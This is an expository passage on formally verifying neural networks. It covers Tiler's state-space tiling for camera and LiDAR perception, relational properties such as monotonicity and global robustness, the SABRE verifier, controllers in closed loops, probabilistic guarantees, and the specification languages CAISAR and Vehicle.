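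Half of this bound comes from the box, which includes pairs such as (0.4, 0.5) that the sensors cannot produce. The other half comes from comparing ranges instead of matching each output with its own true value. For a tile of width w, the bound is 2w, so smaller tiles reduce both kinds of slack.

This slack also makes the method incomplete, even with a complete verifier. When a tile fails, the verifier has found an input in the box that produces a bad output, but the sensor may be unable to record that input.

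### Estimating a camera's position

In the first case study, a camera sits above a straight, flat road with a centerline and two side lines. The state consists of the camera's sideways offset from the centerline, between −40 and 40 units, and its viewing angle, between −60° and 60°. Yang and Rinard suggest treating one unit as about 5 centimeters, so the camera is a meter above the ground and can be up to two meters off center.

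The 32-by-32 greyscale picture is rendered by tracing one ray from each pixel to the point it hits. The upper half of the picture always shows a black sky. In the lower half, a pixel's brightness depends only on how far to the side its ray meets the road. As the camera moves within a tile, this sideways position takes its extreme values at the tile's corners or at a few other points given by a formula. These extremes determine each pixel's brightness range, and the ranges form the box.

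The network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 100 units, and two outputs for the offset and angle. It has the same design as the small convolutional digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified, and with pictures of this size it has 6,244 ReLUs. Yang and Rinard trained it on 130,000 rendered pictures from a slightly wider range of positions than the specification covers.

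For step 4, Yang and Rinard used the mixed-integer encoding and progressive bounds tightening of Tjeng and colleagues, but had the solver find the largest and smallest value of each output instead of looking for a wrong label. The four problems for a tile share the same bounds on the ReLUs, so Tiler computes those bounds only once. The 2019 version of *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* acknowledges Vincent Tjeng's help with the MIPVerify package, which suggests that Yang and Rinard used the software as well as the method.

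Yang and Rinard divided the state space into 960,000 tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, which required solving 3.84 million mixed-integer programs. This took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly 0.56 seconds of processor time per program. They also sampled positions within every tile to see how large the actual errors get.

| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proven bound on the error, all states | 12.66 units | 7.13° |
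| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units | 4.08° |
| Proven bound for 99% of the state space | 2.65 units | 3.69° |

The proof therefore guarantees that the estimated offset is never wrong by more than about 63 centimeters, and sampling found an error of about 46 centimeters. Errors this large may well be too much for a vehicle in a lane 2.5 meters wide. The map of error bounds is probably more useful than the worst figure, because it shows where the network is reliable. In most of the tiles with large bounds, the network actually makes large errors.

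Comparing ranges can add at most 0.1 units, the tile's width, to the bound for the offset. The rest of the gap between 9.12 and 12.66 must come from the boxes or from larger errors that sampling missed.

Total running time is lowest with tiles of size 0.2. Smaller tiles take longer because there are more of them, and larger tiles take longer because many more ReLUs become unstable. Yang and Rinard therefore added an adaptive version, which works like interval refinement. It starts with tiles of 0.2 and stops dividing them at 0.05. It also divides a tile if its solver runs for more than five seconds.

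The tolerance was 2.65 units and 3.69°. The adaptive version of Tiler verified 99.7% of the state space in 9.05 hours, while the version with a fixed tile size of 0.05 took 45.5 hours to verify the same share. With fixed sizes of 0.2 and 0.4, Tiler verified only 85.2% and 13.5%, respectively.

### Classifying signs from laser scans

In the second case study, a network classifies the shape of a road sign from a LiDAR scan. A LiDAR sensor sends out laser beams, here in a 32-by-32 array, and measures the distance to the first object each beam hits. The state consists of the sensor's angle, its distance from the sign, and the sign's shape, which is a square, a triangle or a circle. The sign has the same shape in every state in a tile, so the verifier only has to show that the network gives that shape the highest score.

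Each measurement has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, so no finite box contains every possible scan. Yang and Rinard extend each range by five standard deviations in both directions. A scan then falls inside the box with probability above 99.9%, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If the errors of the 1,024 beams are independent, about one scan in 1,700 falls outside. A sensor that took ten scans per second would produce such a scan about every three minutes, although the network might still classify it correctly. Extending the ranges by six standard deviations would reduce the rate to about one in 500,000, but the boxes would be larger and harder to verify.

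They tested an ordinary ReLU network with the mixed-integer method and a binarized network with a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true. A binarized network's weights and unit outputs can each take only two values.

| Network | Tiles per shape | Time | State space verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,400 | 17,124 s | 96.9% |
| Ordinary | 21,600 | 35,599 s | 98.6% |
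| Ordinary | Adaptive | 7,563 s | 98.6% |
| Binarized | 5,400 | 34.9 s | 96.3% |
| Binarized | 21,600 | 180.9 s | 98.3% |
| Binarized | Adaptive | 34.8 s | 98.3% |

The binarized network was about 200 to 500 times faster to verify, with nearly the same coverage. Yang and Rinard verified the ordinary network for every position of a triangular sign. In some of the tiles that failed, they found misclassified inputs that did not look like scans of the sign, so those errors came from slack in the boxes. Other misclassified inputs did resemble real scans, which suggests a weakness in the network.

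### Recognizing inputs outside the specification

The guarantee is useful only if the system can tell whether the specification covers a given input. Checking this exactly is hard, so Tiler saves its boxes and checks whether a new input lies in any of them. In the lamp example, if the tiles are 0.1 wide, the readings (0.2, 0.8) lie outside every box, so the system would reject them. It would accept (0.44, 0.46), even though no brightness can produce those readings either. This does little harm because the output for this pair, 0.42, is still within the range the verifier computed for the box.

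Searching all 960,000 boxes takes 1.04 seconds per picture. Using the network's answer to narrow the search reduces this to 0.04 seconds. If the picture is legitimate, its true position is within 12.66 units and 7.13° of the network's answer, so only the boxes for those positions can contain it.

Yang and Rinard tested the check on 500 pictures from the specified scene, 500 with random noise added to every pixel, and 500 of a wider road with a double centerline. The check accepted all of the first group and rejected all the others. The boxes cover every legitimate picture by construction, so the perfect acceptance rate shows only that the code works. The rejections are better evidence for the check, although both kinds of illegitimate picture differ from the originals in many pixels.

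Some mismatches cannot be detected from the picture. Suppose the road, its lines and the camera's height are all twice as large as the specification assumes. A camera 60 units off center then takes the same picture as one 30 units off center in the original scene. The check accepts the picture, and the network outputs an offset of at most 42.66, which is wrong by more than 17 units. The proof is still valid, but this scene violates its assumptions about the road and the camera.

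### What the model leaves out

The modeled road has no curves, cars, shadows or rain, and its sky is always black. The check would probably reject almost any real photograph. Rejecting them is safer than giving an unreliable answer, but the proof doesn't cover how the network would perform on a real road. A specification could include bounded sensor noise by widening each pixel's range, which would make the boxes larger. Modeling weather and traffic would require many more state variables.

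Each new variable multiplies the number of tiles. If Yang and Rinard let the camera's height vary and divided it into 100 steps, the same computation would take about nine weeks instead of 15 hours. With a fourth variable of 100 steps, it would take 17 years. Adaptive tiling would shorten these times, but the number of tiles would still grow quickly. Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems with few state variables, and suggest checking only selected regions when there are more. Even so, tiling the states takes far less computation than tiling the images directly, because nearly all possible images are ones that no camera could take.

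The method also needs a task with a clear physical state, such as a camera's position. Nobody has a list of variables that generates every handwritten 7, for example. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is still no established way to mathematically model the wide range of images a system might encounter.

### Learned and geometric camera models

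The observation process can be learned instead of written by hand. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce plausible camera images for an aircraft taxiing controller. In a GAN, a generator network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The verifier then analyzes the generator and the controller as one network, as in the LinearizeNN benchmark.

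Encoding the observation process in the verification problem can also remove the slack that comes from boxes. In the lamp example, the process is linear, so a mixed-integer program can include x₁ = s and x₂ = s as constraints and maximize the difference between the output and s. The maximum is exactly zero, and a single solve covers all brightness levels without dividing them into tiles. A generator made of ReLUs can be included in the same way, although the combined network is larger and may be slow to verify.

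The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so the 2021 paper also measures the generator's recall, an estimate of the fraction of plausible images it can produce. High recall makes the proof more relevant to the real camera, but as a statistical measurement it can't guarantee that the generator covers every image the camera might take.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) later applied the approach to larger systems. It combines several steps of the control loop into one larger network so the verifier can analyze them together. One test case is an emergency braking system. The paper describes itself as the first attempt at this kind of analysis for a control loop with convolutional and transformer layers.

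Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) return to explicit geometry in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They map states to images using geometric transformations that a verifier can bound. They prove that the computed set of reachable states includes every state the system can reach, provided the mapping describes the camera correctly.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) automates the step that Yang and Rinard worked out by hand for their road. Given a continuous range of camera positions, it computes constraints that enclose every image the camera could take. It works on Gaussian splats, which represent a three-dimensional scene as many soft, colored blobs, usually fitted to photographs, so the scenes can look much more realistic than Yang and Rinard's grey road with three lines. Rendering them requires inverting matrices and sorting the blobs by depth.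 Standard bounding methods don't handle either operation directly, so the paper develops bounds for both. It reports that its method runs 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier method of this kind, which handled mesh scenes.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) calculates the weights of a generative network from the geometry of the camera and the object instead of learning them from data. The generator's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on training, but the geometry must still match the real scene.

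### Choosing a tolerance and checking the model

Whether an offset error of 63 centimeters is acceptable depends on how the rest of the system uses the estimate. Hsieh et al. (2021) start with a safety condition for the whole system and analyze the software that uses the perception network's output. They combine this analysis with data to infer a simplified model of perception that keeps the system safe. The model describes the errors that the system can tolerate instead of specifying every correct output.

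*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the possibility that the model of perception is wrong. It represents uncertainty about perception errors with confidence intervals, then checks the safety of a system whose transition probabilities can lie anywhere within those intervals. A separate validation step measures how well the assumptions hold. The two case studies, a waypoint-following task and a simulated car climbing a hill, show a trade-off between safety within the model and the model's validity. Wider intervals are more likely to include the real error rates, but they also allow worse behavior, which makes the system harder to prove safe.

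## Properties that one linear query cannot state

Every query so far, including the one for each of Yang and Rinard's tiles, checks a property that a single input can refute. Many useful properties cannot be refuted by one input. Suppose the two-input network scores loan applications, A means "approve", and x₁ is the applicant's income. A bank might require that a higher income never reduces A's lead over B. At x₂ = 0.8, raising x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers A − B from −0.3 to −0.5, so the network breaks this rule, but it takes both inputs to show the violation.

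### Linking two copies of a network

The bank's rule is an example of monotonicity, which requires that an output never falls when a certain input rises. An ordinary query has one set of input variables and one set of outputs, so it cannot compare two runs of the network. It could fix the first input at (0.4, 0.8) and check whether any higher x₁ brings A − B below −0.3, but that would cover only one of infinitely many starting points.

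The solution is to put two copies of the network into the same program. Both have the same weights, but each has its own inputs, ReLU outputs and binary variables. Linear constraints then link the inputs: x₂′ = x₂ and x₁′ ≥ x₁. The solver looks for the largest drop,

(A − B) − (A′ − B′).

In the example, the largest drop is 1, between (0, 1) and (1, 1). If we add the constraint x₂ ≤ 0.5, the largest drop is zero, so the rule holds on that half of the domain. A weaker rule, that raising x₁ never changes the label from A to B, holds on the whole domain. The bank may care only about the weaker rule.

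A verifier that accepts a single network can still check such rules if someone merges the copies into one larger network. Here the merged network would have four ReLUs, take x₁, x₂ and the increase in x₁ as inputs, and output the drop.

The merged network has twice as many ReLUs, so with U unstable ReLUs in each copy, the worst-case number of combinations rises from 2ᵁ to 2²ᵁ. Both inputs can also be anywhere in the domain, so the verifier no longer benefits from searching a small region.

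Checking monotonicity in a network with one hidden layer requires only one copy of the network. In the example, A − B changes with x₁ at a rate of a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the binary variables of the two ReLUs. The rate is negative only when h₁ is off and h₂ is on, and the solver can search for inputs that produce those states. In deeper networks, the rate involves products of binary variables, which require extra constraints. This method also requires access to the ReLUs, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that the first VNN-LIB format cannot express properties of hidden units.

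Other relational properties differ mainly in how they link the copies.

| Property | Copies | Link between inputs | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Two of one network | One input is higher, the rest are equal | The output falls |
| Fairness | Two of one network | Only sensitive features differ | The labels differ |
| Global robustness | Two of one network | The inputs are within ε of each other | The outputs differ by more than δ |
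| Equivalence | One each of two networks | The inputs are identical | The labels or scores differ too much |
| Robustness to a universal perturbation | One for each image | The same change applies to every image | The network mislabels all the images |

Bollig's fairness property for loans requires that two applicants who differ only in features such as gender or ethnicity get the same decision. A network could pass this check and still treat two groups very differently if its decisions depend on other features that correlate with the sensitive ones. An applicant's address is one such feature when the groups tend to live in different places.

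Equivalence is useful when engineers want to replace a large network with a smaller one. A proof of equivalence shows that both networks give the same label to every input in the region, even where that label is wrong.

Two copies of the network can be enough even when a property relates many more than two inputs. Bollig's example is a network that predicts a candidate's votes from the ages of a group of people, where the order of the ages should not matter. Ten people can appear in 3,628,800 orders, but combinations of two moves produce all of them: swapping the first two people and moving the last person to the front. If neither move ever changes the prediction, no reordering does, so two queries with two copies each are enough to check the property.

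### Global robustness

Local robustness concerns changes to one known input. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* defines a global version for a box Ω of inputs. An output N_ℓ is (ε, δ)-globally robust if, for all y and ŷ in Ω,

‖y − ŷ‖∞ ≤ ε implies |N_ℓ(y) − N_ℓ(ŷ)| ≤ δ.

The definition limits how far a score can move and does not mention labels. A version that required equal labels would fail for any classifier that assigns more than one label within the box, because some inputs lie next to the boundary between labels. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a compromise, confidence-based robustness, which allows the label to change only near such a boundary.

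If Ω is the whole domain of the two-input network, the output is A − B and ε is 0.1, the largest possible change in the output is 0.2. This change occurs, for example, between (0.6, 0.2), where A − B is 0.3, and (0.5, 0.3), where it is 0.1. A verifier that bounds each copy separately can only show that the change is at most 2, however small ε is, because A − B ranges from −1.1 to 0.9 over the domain.

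A better method tracks the differences between the copies. Let d₁ be the difference between the two inputs to h₁, and e₁ the difference between its two outputs. Define d₂ and e₂ in the same way for h₂. Since x₁ and x₂ can each change by 0.1, d₁ and d₂ lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges or reverses a difference, so e always lies between 0 and d. The linear relaxation of this condition is

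(d − 0.2)/2 ≤ e ≤ (d + 0.2)/2.

The change in A − B is e₁ − e₂, and the relaxation limits it to 0.3. To prove the true limit of 0.2, the verifier can split on the signs of d₁ and d₂:

- If d₂ is zero or more, so is e₂. Since e₁ is at most 0.2, the change is at most 0.2.
- If d₂ is negative and d₁ is zero or more, the change is at most d₁ − d₂. This equals −2 times the change in x₂, so it is at most 0.2.
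- If both are negative, e₁ is at most zero and e₂ is at least d₂, so the change is again at most 0.2.

Swapping the two inputs turns a rise into a fall, so the same limit applies in both directions.

This one proof gives a local guarantee at many points. If the winning label leads by more than 0.2, no input change of up to 0.1 can produce a different label. A user can check a new input's lead from its scores, without rerunning the verifier. However, this test misses some robust inputs. At (0.2, 0.5), B leads by only 0.1, yet no change of up to 0.1 gives the label A.

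*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* presents SABRE, a verifier that splits on the signs of differences, as in this example. SABRE first runs RaVeN, an earlier verifier that bounds the differences without splitting, and splits only if RaVeN fails. The paper compares SABRE with ordinary ReLU splitting on 817 global robustness problems.

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Extra with SABRE | Extra with ordinary ReLU splitting |
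|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 |
| Road signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE solved another 204, which left 498 (61%) unsolved. The time limits ranged from seven minutes for the aircraft networks to two hours for the hardest image problems. The choice of split matters a great deal, since SABRE solved only 116 extra problems when it chose its splits at random.

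Ordinary splitting did better than SABRE on the photographs because of the problems with the smallest ε. At ε = 1/256, ordinary splitting solved 16 extra problems and SABRE solved 5, but at 3/256 ordinary splitting solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. The paper attributes ordinary splitting's advantage to the larger number of unstable ReLUs in that network and to the small differences between the copies, which leave little for SABRE's splits to improve.

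Unlike ordinary splitting, SABRE is incomplete. After it fixes the sign of every difference, each e can still be anywhere between 0 and d, so some slack may remain.

For the image networks, "global" means within a box Ω around one seed image, where no pixel differs from the seed by more than 12/256. Only the aircraft problems use the network's operating range. RaVeN and SABRE together solved 47% of those problems, although each network has only about 300 ReLUs.

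### Questions inside questions

Bollig defines a logic that can express each property in the first table as a short formula. Its formulas combine linear inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", and can also express that a given network maps x to y. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can in principle decide any such formula.

To find a violation of one of these relational properties, the solver searches for numbers that satisfy certain conditions. Bollig shows that this search is NP-complete however many networks the formula mentions. This is the same complexity class as an ordinary query, although the extra copies can make the search much slower in practice.

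Properties that combine "for all" with "there exists" are harder to check. Suppose the bank promises that every rejected applicant could win approval by earning more. For every input with label B, there must then be a higher x₁ that gives A. The two-input network violates this property at x₂ = 0.8, where no income is high enough. To find such a violation, a solver needs an applicant for whom no higher income works, but a mixed-integer program can only determine whether suitable values exist. A tool could try applicants one at a time, with a separate search for each, but there are infinitely many, so it would also need a way to rule out whole groups at once. Bollig's general decision procedure handles such formulas by translating them into automata, which can grow exponentially during the translation.

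### Curved rules and smooth activations

A mixed-integer linear program cannot contain x₂² or a sigmoid, so these must be approximated with straight lines. For a proof to remain valid, the approximation must not exclude any real violation of the property.

Consider the rule that the two-input network must answer A whenever x₂ is at most 0.4 and x₁ ≥ x₂² + 0.36. The rule is true, and A's smallest lead is 0.02, at (0.52, 0.4). To prove it with linear constraints, we need a region that contains every input the rule covers. The line 0.4x₂ − 0.04 never rises above the curve x₂², so we can replace the condition with

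x₁ ≥ 0.4x₂ + 0.32.

The solver then finds a lead of −0.02 at (0.48, 0.4). This is a false counterexample because the rule applies at x₂ = 0.4 only if x₁ is at least 0.52. The approximation error there is 0.04, larger than the true lead.

Using two lines, 0.2x₂ − 0.01 for x₂ up to 0.2 and 0.6x₂ − 0.09 above that, reduces the largest error to 0.01. The smallest lead becomes 0.01, which proves the rule. Doubling the number of pieces cuts the error to a quarter, but each additional piece requires another binary variable or a separate query.

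A line that looks more accurate can invalidate the proof. The line 0.4x₂ meets the curve at both ends of the range, x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0.4, but lies above it in between. At x₂ = 0.2, the rule applies from x₁ = 0.4 upward, but a program with this line would check only inputs with x₁ of at least 0.44. It would return "holds" without checking inputs with x₁ from 0.4 up to 0.44.

If a piecewise-linear function p approximates a smooth activation function to within e, the program should let the unit's output lie anywhere between p(x) − e and p(x) + e. Setting the output to exactly p(x) would instead prove the property for a different network. Later layers multiply these errors by their weights. If 100 units each have an error of up to 0.001 and feed the final score through weights of size 0.5, the score can be off by 0.05, so the proof succeeds only if the property holds by a margin of more than 0.05.

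Another option is a verifier that computes suitable lines itself. According to the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, α,β-CROWN supports sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions. It can also branch on them. PyRAT handles sigmoid and softmax, but its developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks. Splitting a sigmoid produces shorter curves rather than the two straight pieces that result from splitting a ReLU at zero. Repeated splitting can eventually prove a property that holds with some margin over a bounded region, but it may never settle one that holds with no margin.

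Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide the formulas of Bollig's logic for networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. Deciding them is equivalent to an open problem that Alfred Tarski posed about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function.

### Controllers over time

When a network controls a machine, each action affects the next input. A query about one decision can show that the network brakes when an obstacle is close, but not that the car stops in time. In a typical requirement given by Bollig, a variable that reaches a critical threshold must soon fall back below it. To check this, a verifier needs a model of how the machine responds to each action.

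Suppose a network steers a cart whose position relative to the center of a track is s, and outputs the correction u = −0.5s. The next position is s + u. If s starts between −1 and 1, a verifier can compute the range of u, use it to find the range of the next position, and repeat.

| Step | True range of positions | Range if s and u vary separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
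| 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.25 to 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.125 to 0.125 | −3.375 to 3.375 |

The cart approaches the center, but the computed range grows because it includes cases where the cart is on the right and the network steers it further right. The verifier has to record how u depends on s, which zonotopes and star sets can do for linear relationships. CORA and NNV, two of the competition tools that use such shapes, can also analyze networks inside a control loop. CORA's developers give the example of a car that must keep a safe distance.

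If the dynamics are linear, a mixed-integer program can avoid the growing error by including a copy of the network for every time step. For a controller with 300 ReLUs, 20 steps require 6,000 ReLUs. This method can also check that something happens by a deadline. To prove that the cart is within 0.1 of the center after four steps, the solver searches for a path that leaves it farther away. No such path exists, because the distance after four steps is at most 0.0625.

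A proof for all future times can be simpler than one for 20 steps. If every position between −1 and 1 leads to a position in the same range, a cart that starts there can never leave. Checking this takes one query about one step, with s added to the network's output. The Cersyve benchmark described earlier uses the same idea. Finding a suitable set of states, or a suitable Lyapunov function for other properties, is difficult, and the check can still be slow. The α,β-CROWN team reports that its newest method cut the running time for Lyapunov conditions by more than half.

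A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state after each. A verifier can handle sequences of a fixed length by again using one copy of the network per step. But Bollig proves that if sequences can be any length, no algorithm can always determine whether some sequence makes the network's output reach one half. The proof covers recurrent networks that update their state with ReLUs and compute their output with a sigmoid.

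### Proportions and probabilities

A single counterexample refutes "the network is always right", but not "the network is right 99% of the time". Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, so they don't measure how common counterexamples are. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use "quantitative verification" to mean computing the proportion of inputs that satisfy a postcondition.

For a small network, we can calculate the proportion exactly. The two-input network outputs A on a region with corners at (0.1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.45). The region's area is 0.304, so the network labels 30.4% of the domain A. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods that work backward from an output to find such regions. In a large network, the region can have an enormous number of pieces, and computing the volume of even one piece is slow when there are hundreds of inputs.

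Branch and bound can give a range for the proportion of a region where a property holds. Suppose a verifier has proved the property on 90% of the region by volume, shown that it fails throughout another 4%, and timed out on the rest. The true proportion is then between 90% and 96%. Yang and Rinard gave a lower bound of this kind when they showed that their network met its tolerance on at least 99.7% of the state space.

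These figures treat all parts of the region as equally likely. If most real inputs to the two-input network had x₂ above 0.5, the network would almost never output A. Average accuracy therefore depends on how often each input occurs, which usually has to be estimated from a sample.

The accuracy of sampling does not depend on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test on 10,000 random inputs estimates the true error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. If none of them fails, the failure rate is below 0.03% with the same confidence. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion inputs without a failure. Even then, some inputs could fail, and an attacker might find one.

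NNV includes a statistical method based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample to set a bound that a new output will satisfy with a chosen probability. NNV's developers say that this method scales better to large networks and inputs than their geometric methods, but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A bank that wants to limit the average number of bad loans could accept such a guarantee, but it would be much weaker protection against someone who searches for inputs that violate the bound.

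### Languages for richer specifications

Engineers can merge copies of a network and negate properties by hand, but they can easily make mistakes. Several languages let them write the property in a form closer to ordinary mathematics, which a program then translates.

CAISAR, a platform built by Alberti and colleagues, uses WhyML, a language from an established system for verifying ordinary software. A specification can load several networks, apply them to vectors, do arithmetic on the results and use "for all" and "there exists". One example requires that two networks with five inputs between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 0.125 in their first output. Another passes one network's output to a second network and requires that, for every example in a dataset, the final label stay the same when the original input changes by up to 0.01.

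CAISAR translates such statements by editing the network itself, which automates the merging described above. It can join two networks and add the specification's arithmetic as further operations, then produce queries for any of nine existing verifiers. It also converts support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into the same form. With ten classes, the converted machine makes 45 pairwise comparisons and then counts the votes.

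Vehicle is a functional programming language with a stricter type system than CAISAR's. A type can include the size of an image, so the compiler can reject a specification that passes a network an image of the wrong size. CAISAR's types do not record input sizes. Vehicle can also export a verified property to Agda, a tool for writing computer-checked proofs, where an engineer can use the property as one step in a proof about a whole system. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both languages, note that Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and cannot make several work together. They consider CAISAR weaker at building large specifications out of smaller ones.

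Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, a format for the queries that verifiers read, adds the formal definitions that the first version lacked and allows a query to include more than one network. A tool can therefore give a verifier a relational property of several networks without first combining them into one.

No specification language makes the resulting query easier to solve. In the global robustness example, a verifier that bounds the two copies separately obtains a limit of 2, while one that tracks the differences between them can prove a limit of 0.2 from the same specification. A verifier must also support every operation that the translation adds to the network. A CAISAR user could write down the bank's promise to rejected applicants, but a verifier that searches for a single counterexample could not decide whether the promise holds.

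The meaning of a proof also depends on the network file. Both languages use ONNX, a common file format for networks that has no formal definition of its operations. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, as an operation that takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For some other operations, it refers readers to software library manuals. A working group is developing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical systems.

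### Properties with no formal statement

All these methods require a property that someone can write down exactly. For many tasks nobody can write one, and the reasons vary.

The obstacle for pictures of a 7 is that, as discussed earlier, we have no definition of what counts as one. A second network could judge whether a picture shows a 7, and CAISAR could combine the two networks in a single specification, but the proof would show only that the two networks agree.

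Fairness is hard to specify because people disagree about what it requires. The formula for loans expresses one view, that a decision should not depend directly on gender or ethnicity. If fairness instead means equal approval rates for different groups, it needs another formula, about proportions, whose result would depend on who applies. A verifier can check either formula, but checking them does not show which one the bank should adopt.

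Sometimes the output rule is clear, but nobody can define the set of inputs the network could encounter in use. Cordeiro and colleagues argue there is no reason to demand any particular behavior on inputs outside that set. Checking global robustness over all pixel values would cover vast numbers of images that look like static, and a network could fail on those without making a mistake in practice.

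A user of CAISAR or Vehicle could name the missing condition, such as `isRealisticPhoto`, and use that name throughout a specification. Someone would still have to define the condition before either tool could produce a query.
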